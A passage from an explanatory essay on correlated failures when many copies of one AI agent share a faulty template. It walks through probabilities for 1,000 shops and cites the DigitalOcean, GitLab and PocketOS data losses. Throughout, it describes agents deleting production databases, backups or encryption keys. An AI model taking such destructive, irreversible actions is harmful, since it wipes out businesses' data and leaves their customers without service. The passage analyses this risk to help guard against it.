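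Agents could repeat an error on that scale if many copies shared one wrong default. Suppose 1,000 small shops use the same website template, and each has a 0.1% chance every month of losing its production database to an agent. On average, one shop a month loses its data. If the accidents are independent, more than five in the same month should happen about once in 140 years, and the hosting company's support staff can cope. Now suppose the whole risk comes from a fault in the template, such as a reset script that falls back on production when no address is set, and that one update to the agent would trigger it everywhere. The average is still one shop a month, but all 1,000 lose their data together, about once in 83 years. Real systems will be somewhere in between, but copies of one agent, running the same model with the same instructions, are closer to the second case than 1,000 separate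 engineers would be.

The outcome then depends on whether a copy survives that the agent can't reach. DigitalOcean lost no data in 2017 because it deliberately kept a replica running behind the main database, and the deletion hadn't reached it yet. GitLab was mostly lucky. Its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version, and nobody noticed because the mail system rejected the warnings. An engineer happened to have copied production into staging six hours earlier, so GitLab lost only the data from those six hours, including about 5,000 projects and 700 new accounts. A faulty template could also destroy such copies, for instance by telling agents to delete old backups to save space.

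PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had still spent a Saturday without their bookings. A few hours of missing records could do much more harm at a hospital or in a payment system. Some targets can't be restored at all. Deleting an encryption key can be worse than deleting a database, because without the key the stored data and every backup encrypted with it become unreadable. In a list of cloud resources, such a key may look like a short entry that nobody has changed for years.
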